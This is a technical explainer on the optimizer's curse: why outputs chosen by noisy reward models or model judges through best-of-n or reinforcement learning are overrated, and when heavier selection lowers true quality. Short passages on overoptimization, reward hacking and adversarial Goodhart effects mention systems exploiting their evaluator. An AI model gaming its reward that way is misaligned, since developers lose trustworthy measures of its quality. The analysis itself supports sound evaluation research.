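# The optimizer's curse when a noisy learned evaluator selects AI outputs

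## Why the best-scoring output is usually overrated

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. It also arises when an AI system produces many outputs and keeps the one that a learned model scores highest, and when developers train a model to produce high-scoring outputs.

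Suppose a language model writes four summaries of an article, each worth 6 out of 10. A second model gives each summary a 5 or a 7 with equal probability, independently of the others, so its scores are right on average. The top score will be a 7 unless all four summaries get a 5, which has a probability of 1 in 16. So 15 times out of 16 the winning summary is overrated, and the winning score averages 6.875 even though every summary is worth 6. This happens because picking the highest score favors summaries that the second model scored too high.

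The *generator* is the model that writes the outputs, and the *candidates* are its outputs for one prompt. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the scores. *True quality* is what the evaluator's designers want the scores to measure. Experimenters usually have to approximate it with a *held-out check*, a measure not used in selection or training. *Evaluator error* is the score minus true quality, and the *overstatement* is the expected evaluator error of the selected candidate, which is 0.875 points in the example.

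Two kinds of evaluator are common. A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A *model judge* is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to grade an output or choose the better of two.

There are also two common ways to use the scores. The simpler is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from the generator for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning from a learned reward* changes the generator, called the policy in this setting. The evaluator scores the generator's outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original generator. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment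 Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution of this penalized problem, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This method doesn't select a single winner, but errors in the score still affect an output's probability in the same way as quality does. If the evaluator overrates an output by an amount e, that output gets an extra factor of exp(e/β), which is about 7.4 when e is 1 and β is 0.5.

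### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea is much older than language models. In 1971, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) published a paper on sealed bids for drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on at one sale and then run short of money for a couple of years, and their job was to prevent a repeat. They called the problem the winner's curse.

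*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the mechanism using auctions for oil leases. A tract is worth roughly the same to every bidder because it holds the same oil whoever drills it. But the companies' experts disagree widely about its value, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most. Winning is therefore evidence that a company overestimated the value, and the evidence is stronger when it had more rivals. Capen and his co-authors wrote that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill." *On Competitive Bidding* later supported their hypothesis with a formal model and extended it well beyond oil leases.

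An evaluator that underrates outputs on average can still overrate the one it scores highest. Thaler describes an experiment that shows the same effect in auctions. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was $5.13, yet the winning bid averaged $10.01 across 48 auctions.

The same disappointment can occur without an auction. In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about decisions in general and used "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a choice delivers and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler adopted the term and studied a single decision maker, with no rivals, who ranks options by noisy estimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the auction version and these two as regression to the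 mean. It applies them to learned models, noting that even a model that is very accurate on its training data has some errors, which optimizing against the model can systematically exploit.

Smith and Winkler's basic example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero. More generally, for three equally valuable options, the average overstatement is 85% of the estimates' standard deviation. This percentage grows with the number of options, reaching 154% for ten.

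Equal options are an extreme case, since even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler also spaced the true values apart, at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same noise. As Δ grows, the truly best option wins more often and the overstatement shrinks. Their original figures for this case were wrong. After a reader pointed out the mistake, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a *Correction to* the paper that traced it to their simulation. Even at a separation of 1.0, where the best option wins 73% of the time, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 originally printed. At 2.0, the expected overstatement is 0.21, not 0.05. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the original figure.

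### The proof

The general result requires only an unbiased evaluator, meaning that each candidate's expected score equals its true quality. It doesn't require a normal distribution, and the errors may be correlated or differ in size between candidates. The *winner* is the candidate with the highest score, and the *best* is the candidate with the highest true quality, which may be a different one.

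1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's score, because otherwise the best candidate would have won.
2. The best candidate's expected score equals its true quality. Its identity depends only on true quality and not on the scores, so the lack of bias carries over to it.
3. The best candidate's true quality is at least as high as the winner's, by definition. So the winner's expected score is at least as high as its expected true quality.

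If V is an output's score, μ is its true quality, w is the output with the highest score and b is the output with the highest true quality, then E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

The argument in step 2 would fail for the winner because the errors help determine which candidate wins, so knowing that a candidate won changes the error one should expect it to have. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the overstatement is zero only if the best candidate is certain to win. It also shows that a second, independent and unbiased estimate of the winner does not have this bias, because its errors did not affect the choice.

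A learned evaluator is unbiased if its scores for outputs of the same true quality average to that quality. For example, among all the summaries with a true quality of 6 that the generator might have written, some contain features that raise the score and others contain features that lower it, but the scores average 6. Each new candidate is then a new draw of the error as well as of the quality. The average has to be taken over outputs because a reward model normally returns the same score each time it scores the same text. Scoring the winner again with the same reward model would therefore reproduce the original error exactly.

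An evaluator whose scores are right on average for outputs of a given quality can still be wrong on average for outputs with a given score. In the example with four summaries, an output of quality 6 gets an average score of 6, but every output that scores 7 has a quality of 6. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates to correct this second kind of error.

Errors that the candidates share do much less harm. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each high or low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the two errors always coincide, it is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. Similarly, if a reward model wrongly adds two points to every answer to a prompt, the same answer still wins. The curse comes from error that differs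 between candidates for the same prompt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score better. They split the error into a part common to all the rewrites and a part specific to each. With a fresh test set, only the specific part makes the best rewrite's score too high on average.

### Overstatement, true gain and shortfall

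The theorem is about the winner's score and does not imply that picking the winner was a mistake. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes this point about decision trees. The optimizer may be choosing well, and the curse is that a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic. Thaler similarly distinguishes a bidder who loses money from one who makes a smaller profit than expected.

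For AI outputs it helps to keep three quantities apart:

- The overstatement is how far the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average.
- The *true gain* is the winner's true quality minus that of a random candidate. It measures whether selection helped.
- The *shortfall* is the true quality of the best available candidate minus that of the winner. It measures what a perfect evaluator would have added.

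Smith and Winkler's three spaced options show how differently these can behave. The overstatements below come from their correction, and the other two columns follow from the same normal distributions. All values are in standard deviations of the evaluator's error.

| Separation between options | Overstatement | True gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
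| 2.0 | 0.21 | 1.84 | 0.16 |

When the options are equally good, the winner is as overrated as it can be in this set-up, but choosing it does no harm because any other choice would have been just as good. At a separation of 1.0, the winner's score averages about 1.22 while its true quality averages 0.68. The score is too high as a forecast, but selection still does much better than a random pick, which would average zero. The shortfall is largest in the middle row, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter and the evaluator still makes mistakes fairly often.

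So the size of the overstatement is poor evidence of whether selection is doing good or harm. In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, for example, small Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the system kept whichever rewrite scored best on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess fell to between 1 and 5 points. It fell on both TREC, a question-classification task, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but the larger set led to bigger held-out improvements only on TREC.

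The evaluator's own scores cannot establish whether the true gain is positive. Best-of-n raises the average score almost by construction, as Mroueh (2024) shows formally in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Beirami and colleagues prove that the winner beats a fresh sample from the original generator at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4, but the evaluator that selected the winner also judges that comparison. An evaluator whose scores were unrelated to quality could reach the same rate. Even an unbiased evaluator does not guarantee a positive true gain, because bad outputs may get noisier scores than good ones and so be selected disproportionately often.

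No selection rule can return something better than the best of the n candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when true quality is normally distributed, the best candidate is on average at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. This bound grows slowly with n, so even a perfect evaluator gets diminishing returns from more samples.

### Two measures of optimization pressure

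*Optimization pressure* is how hard a procedure pushes outputs toward high scores. For best-of-n, the natural measure is n. Reinforcement learning has no n, so researchers also use the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* between the optimized distribution of outputs and the original one. They compute it by drawing many outputs from the optimized distribution, dividing each output's probability there by its probability under the original generator, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios, which gives a value in nats. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical, and a larger value means typical outputs of the optimized system would have been rarer under the original generator.

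Papers usually convert n into KL divergence with the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than 60 times as much computation and multiplies the KL divergence by about 3.

If all the outputs that the generator could produce are ranked by score, each has a position u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 candidates must all rank below it and any of the n could be the winner. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the selected outputs. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This derivation uses only the order of the scores, so an excellent evaluator and a worthless one produce the same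 KL divergence at the same n. The divergence measures how far selection has moved the outputs, but not whether they improved.

Many papers had treated the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general an upper bound, and that the gap between the bound and the true value can be very large. Their example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising as n grows.

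The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n samples. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and outputs that each have a probability of at most one in a million, that is under 0.0005 nats. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but the formula can overstate the real movement several times over for yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, which do not.

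## How much of the winning score is error

The proof that the winner is overrated does not give the size of the effect, which depends on how widely quality and error vary between candidates. The simplest model that yields a number treats both as Gaussian, meaning that they follow normal distributions. For a single prompt, each candidate's score is

U = V + X,

where V is its true quality and X is the evaluator error. V and X are independent of each other, and each candidate is a new draw of both. Selection depends only on differences between candidates, so it does no harm to set the average of both V and X to zero. The true gain is then just the winner's expected V. If quality has a standard deviation of σ_V and error one of σ_X, the variance of the scores is σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X², because the variances of independent quantities add.

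The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that reflects true quality:

h² = σ_V² / σ_U².

At h² = 1 the evaluator is perfect, and at h² = 0 its scores are pure noise. The symbol comes from breeding, where h² stands for heritability. If a farmer grows seed only from the tallest plants, the next generation is taller than the old average, but by less than the parents were, because some of the parents owed their height to good soil. According to the breeder's equation, the offspring keep a fraction h² of the parents' advantage. Hu and Tang show that selection among candidates with independent scoring errors follows the same equation.

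### Splitting the winner's score

Let κ_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. The winner's score therefore averages σ_U·κ_n. A short argument shows how much of that is quality:

1. Subtract h²U from a candidate's quality V. The remainder is uncorrelated with the score, because V and h²U have the same covariance with U, namely σ_V².
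2. For jointly normal quantities, uncorrelated means independent. So a candidate's quality is h² times its score, plus a remainder that averages zero and is independent of the score.
3. Best-of-n uses only the scores, so it does not favor candidates with high or low remainders. The winner's remainder averages zero, and its expected quality is h² times its expected score.

The winner's expected score then has two parts:

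- true gain = h²·σ_U·κ_n
- overstatement = (1 − h²)·σ_U·κ_n

Suppose there are 16 candidates and both quality and error have a standard deviation of 1. Then σ_U is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The winner scores 2.50 on average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 instead, the winner's average score rises to 3.95, but its average quality falls to 0.79. The table shows the same calculation for other evaluators, with 16 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for quality.

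| Standard deviation of error | Reliability | Winner's score | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 7.28 | 0.43 | 6.85 |

An evaluator with larger errors thus selects worse outputs and gives them higher scores. Anyone who compared evaluators by these scores would prefer the worst one in the table.

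Hu and Tang prove that the split also holds for any particular set of scores. Suppose 16 answers score 6 on average, the top answer scores 9, and h² is 0.5. The winner's quality should then exceed the average quality of the 16 by 1.5 points rather than 3. Developers who know the reliability can shrink a winner's reported score accordingly.

Reliability is rarely what developers report. They more often give an evaluator's pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better output higher. In the Gaussian model the two are linked by

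accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(h)/π,

where h is the square root of the reliability. An accuracy of 65% corresponds to a reliability of 0.21, 75% to 0.50 and 90% to 0.90. So when an evaluator orders three pairs out of four correctly, half of the winner's advantage in score is still error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) plots the same relation between accuracy and reliability for reward models and compares it with measured best-of-n results. Some of them lie well off the curve, and reward models with similar accuracy behaved differently under heavy selection. The conversion is only a rough guide, and it applies only if the test pairs resemble the candidates that the evaluator will have to choose between.

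### What more candidates change

The number of candidates enters both formulas only through κ_n, so more candidates raise the true gain and the overstatement in the same proportion. The share of the winner's score that is error stays at 1 − h² whether n is 4 or 4,000, but the amount of error grows slowly as n increases.

For large n, κ_n is close to √(2 ln n). The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds some high value t shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), so among n draws about n·exp(−t²/2) lie above t. The highest draw should be near the value of t at which that number is 1, and solving for t gives √(2 ln n). The approximation is poor for the values of n that developers commonly use. It gives 1.67 for n = 4, where the true figure is 1.03, and 3.03 for n = 100, where it is 2.51. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation,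 and probability density function*, of extreme values in Gaussian samples, give a formula that is accurate for n up to 100 million:

κ_n ≈ (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

It gives 3.24 for a thousand candidates and 4.87 for a million. In the example with equal spreads, going from 16 candidates to a thousand raises the winner's score from 2.50 to 4.58. The true gain and the overstatement both rise from 1.25 to 2.29.

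Expected true quality never falls as n grows in this model. It equals h² times the score, and h² can't be negative, so a higher-scoring candidate is at least as good on average. With a reliability of 0.01, extra candidates barely help, but their only downside is the compute needed to generate them. The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because under these assumptions a fraction h² of the increase in score is again an increase in true quality.

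Experiments with real reward models contradict this part of the model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that independent Gaussian error would make true quality rise steadily with the score. In their experiments quality rose and then fell, so they concluded that the errors had a different distribution or were not just independent noise. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K also peaked, at 79.3%, and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Such a fall is possible only if the errors are not Gaussian or depend on quality.

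### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Errors shared by all the candidates for a prompt don't change which one wins. Differences in quality between prompts don't affect the choice either, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. The variances in the reliability formula must therefore be measured among the candidates for one prompt. Including shared errors in the error variance would make the evaluator look worse at choosing than it is.

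The way reward models are trained makes it likely that all the scores for a prompt share a large error. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and that the training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to every score for one prompt would not change the objective. Training therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and a 7 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 7 on another. Neither best-of-n nor GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that rescales the scores within each group of outputs for the same prompt, needs scores to be comparable across prompts.

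Neither method removes a preference for some answers over others. Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favors a warm tone when the prompt mentions one demographic group and a direct list when it mentions another. They also gave the reward model Skywork the same response under prompts that differed only in race or gender, and it scored the response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. A uniform bonus would cancel when responses are compared, but this one was larger for responses that the generator had written for those prompts, so it can change which response wins.

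Best-of-n therefore depends on the order of the scores, not their level. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever scores it assigns. In reinforcement learning, however, the paper shows that a perfectly accurate ranking can lead to worse results than a less accurate one. In experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* correlated various measures of reward-model quality with regret, the quality lost by optimizing against the reward model instead of the true reward. For best-of-n, a rank correlation over five responses per prompt correlated with regret at 0.66, compared with only 0.17 for calibration error, which measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

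Hu and Tang tested whether reliability, computed from differences between candidates, predicts how much of a winner's advantage is real. The candidates were rewritten instructions, and the evaluator was a small set of test questions. Error specific to each rewrite made up about 44% to 60% of the error variance, and the rest was shared. They repeatedly chose the best rewrite on one part of a 600-question set and measured it on the other. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the Gaussian formula's predictions of the share of the winner's advantage that remained were off by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the advantage remained. The formula overestimated the share when a few rewrites were very bad, because such outliers increase the variance of quality without making it easier to choose among the good rewrites.

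This supports the arithmetic well, but the case is favorable because a rewrite's score is an average over test questions, and such averages tend to have roughly Gaussian errors. The errors of a learned evaluator need not be close to Gaussian.

### The share of the possible gain

A perfect evaluator would achieve a true gain of σ_V·κ_n, the expected quality of the best candidate. Dividing the actual gain by this gives

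h²·σ_U·κ_n / (σ_V·κ_n) = σ_V / σ_U = h.

Among the candidates for one prompt, the correlation between score and quality is their covariance, σ_V², divided by σ_U·σ_V, which simplifies to σ_V/σ_U. The share of the possible gain that selection obtains, often called the *recovery*, is also σ_V/σ_U, so it equals this correlation regardless of the number of candidates.

Recovery is the square root of reliability, so an evaluator can look much better on recovery than on reliability. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, selection gets half of the possible gain, while three quarters of the winner's advantage in score is error. Recovery also doesn't depend on the units of the score, but overstatement does. If a judge grades from 0 to 100, its overstatement has no meaning until someone converts the scores to the scale of true quality.

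The result is older than machine learning. Psychologists who studied selection by test scores divided a test's gain over random selection by the gain from a perfect test, and Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, recalls an earlier proof that this ratio equals the correlation. The proof assumes that expected quality rises linearly with the score and that scores and quality have distributions of a similar shape, which need not be normal. By the first condition, the winner's expected quality is the correlation times σ_V times its standardized score. By the second, the highest of n standardized scores has the same average as the highest of n standardized qualities, so the two cancel in the ratio. The second condition fails when scores bunch on a few values.

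### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured recovery for a model judge. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from Llama-3.3-70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, graded each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg treated a reference score supplied with the dataset as the true quality, but acknowledged that this score is also a proxy.

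Among answers to the same prompt, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference, compared with 0.47 over all answers to all prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt obtained 21% of the possible gain, even though many developers would consider a correlation of 0.47 acceptable. The highest-scoring answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

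The two correlations differ because most of the variation lay between prompts. Some prompts had good answers from every candidate and others had poor ones, and these differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. Telling apart the answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 (the within-prompt correlation weighted by the remaining variance, √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27). Shuffling the judge's four scores at random within every prompt would still have left an overall correlation of about 0.41, but selection would have gained nothing on average.

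The observed recovery of 21% is somewhat below the 27% that the Gaussian formula predicts. Landesberg ran similar tests with other judges and data, which allow a broader check. Five more judges, released in 2024 and 2025, graded a sample of about 500 of the same prompts. Three public datasets were also used. Part of PPE supplied mathematics problems with known answers, and RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer2 supplied general prompts with rated answers. A small pilot drew all four candidates as fresh samples from one generator and used a stronger model's grades as the reference.

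| Test | Prompts | Candidates | Predicted recovery | Observed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main test | 5,000 | 4 | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 500 | 4 | 70% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 500 | 4 | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 500 | 4 | 47% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | about 500 | 4 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 500 | 4 | 23% | 19% |
| PPE mathematics | 512 | 4 | 30% | 32% |
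| RewardBench 2 | 300 | 4 | 63% | 87% |
| HelpSteer2 | 300 | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Fresh samples from one generator | 24 | 4 | 29% | 2% |

The formula predicts recovery to within about 6 points for all six judges on the Chatbot Arena prompts, and it does equally well on mathematics. It fails on RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer2, where recoveries were 87% and 50% even though the correlations were almost the same. Within-prompt correlation is therefore useful for comparing judges on one kind of candidate set, but a developer who needs to know the recovery has to measure it.

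The last row has the worst result and is closest to ordinary best-of-n, in which all candidates come from the same generator. But that row covers only 24 prompts. In the Gaussian model, the standard error for a sample that small is about 17 percentage points, so a recovery of 2% is weak evidence against the predicted 29%.

The results also depend on which candidates the judge compares. Landesberg's dataset contained a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge had not changed. The formula for reliability explains this, since an obviously bad answer increases σ_V without changing the judge's errors on the other answers. Because reliability depends on the candidates as well as the evaluator, performance on a benchmark full of easy comparisons is weak evidence of how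 well an evaluator will choose between several similar answers.

### Tied scores

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available grades. It gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs, whereas the reference scores tied in only 16%. In 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top grade, so the selection rule chose between them at random. The judge's grades could rule out weaker answers but almost never identify a single winner. Landesberg gives an example with four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, the selected answer has an expected quality of 0.74, and selection achieves none of the possible gain.

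Ties lower the within-prompt correlation, so the figure of 0.27 already includes some of their effect. They also make the distribution of scores differ from that of quality, which Landesberg gives as one explanation for the remaining gap between 27% and 21%.

Real judges give most answers the same few grades, which seems to be a larger problem than the number of grades available. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with fixed noise, reducing a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that offering judges a finer scale did not reduce ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale.

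Wang and colleagues also showed that a language model can favor one answer even when it gives both the same grade. Before the model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible grade. Two answers may both have 8 as their most likely grade, while one has a higher probability of a 9. Using the probability-weighted average grade instead of the most likely grade picked the better answer in 72% of ties for GPT-4o and 69% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Across all pairs in the benchmark, including the many without ties, this raised accuracy from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama.

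Another way to find the hidden preference is to show the judge both answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs whose answers it had also graded separately. The instructions allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable.

| Method | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs in which GPT-5's separate grades tied but the reference preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it chose one in 98% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those choices were right.

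The jump from 21% to 61% probably overstates what a developer would gain. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and these easy cases raised the overall recovery. The test also involved only two candidates at a time. With four candidates, a judge needs six comparisons to cover every pair, and the results must be combined into one choice. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, direct comparison did worse than separate grading. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and both judges used more than twice as many tokens. In an analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery instead rose from 21% to 51%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

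These results are hard to reconcile. GPT-5's separate grades recovered 80% of the possible gain in the 40-prompt test but 21% in the main one, so the small sample may be unrepresentative. There is strong evidence that direct comparison helps with pairs, but whether it helps with larger sets is unsettled.

Breaking ties helps only as far as the new information reflects quality. Landesberg had the judge grade each answer five times and averaged the grades, which cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29% but raised the accuracy of the judge's choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Using answer length to adjust the grades also broke ties and raised recovery by an average of 2.6 points across five judges, but the adjusted grades ordered fewer pairs correctly. Rescaling the grades without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% and left recovery almost unchanged.

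## When more selection makes outputs worse

Extra candidates do no harm in the Gaussian model, because outputs with higher scores are always at least as good on average. Quality declines only if outputs in some high range of scores are worse on average than lower-scoring outputs and the search is large enough to reach that range. *Overoptimization* is the stage where further selection raises scores but lowers true quality.

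### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the score is quality plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. The optimizer's curse is of this kind.
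- *Extremal*: selection reaches outputs for which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

If the only problem is regressional, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, and Bayes' rule can correct its score, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes. Extremal effects are harder to correct. An evaluator may have learned a simplified relation that is accurate only for ordinary outputs. The relation may also change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. In both cases, a correction estimated from ordinary outputs can fail for the extreme outputs that selection picks.

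*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example of the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then favors longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this effect was likely to look much like regressional error in its data, and adversarial effects were unlikely to appear because the models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

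### A rare output with a top score

Suppose one output in 1,000 gets a higher score than any normal output but has a true quality of −5. The rest follow the Gaussian model, with a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error. If a bad output appears among the candidates, it wins. With a share p of bad outputs, the chance that at least one appears among n candidates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If none appears, the winner's expected quality is 0.71·κ_n, as before. Altogether,

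expected true quality = (1 − p)ⁿ · 0.71·κ_n − 5·[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

For n = 100 this gives 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 5 = 1.13.

| Candidates | Chance of a bad output | Quality if there is none | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −2.32 |

Expected quality peaks at about 45 candidates, and at about 350, selection does no better than a random pick. The benefit of extra candidates grows very slowly, while the risk at first grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates, so even a rare flaw eventually outweighs the benefit.

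Ordinary tests would probably miss this flaw. It lowers the evaluator's pairwise accuracy only from 75% to about 74.9%, and a sample of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones.

### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Quality can also decline without any freak outputs. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores in each group are Gaussian, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The averages matter most when there are few candidates. With many, the highest score in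 each group is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above that group's mean, so the group with the larger spread wins. Setting the two highest scores equal gives a rough turning point:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point is about 7 candidates. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the turning point rises to about 3,000. The formula ignores how common right answers are and doesn't give the exact optimum, but it shows that a small difference in spread can greatly change the safe number of candidates. Pairwise accuracy is little help in finding that number. If right answers score higher than wrong ones more than half the time, going from one candidate to two improves accuracy, but going from 100 to 1,000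 may not.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often had larger variance, and in some settings accuracy fell as n grew. *BEACON* (2025) similarly found that the Nemotron reward model's scores for right and wrong answers were each roughly normal but had different means and variances. These findings are compatible with the earlier result that Gaussian errors do no harm, because that result assumed the same error distribution at every level of quality.

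Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways quality can change as the number of candidates grows: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that under best-of-n, any bounded measure of quality has at most one turning point. The theorem is too general. Suppose an output is good only if its score ranks between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, or in the top 0.001%. Best-of-n then returns a good output about 10% of the time with one candidate, 95% with 50, 6% with 5,000, and almost always with a million, so quality turns twice. The theorem does hold if expected quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

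### Light and heavy tails

Error unrelated to quality can also undo the gains from selection if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and a *light tail* otherwise. The normal distribution has a light tail, and a value more than 8 standard deviations above the mean is about 50 billion times rarer than one more than 4 above it. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and doubling x makes such an error only 8 times rarer.

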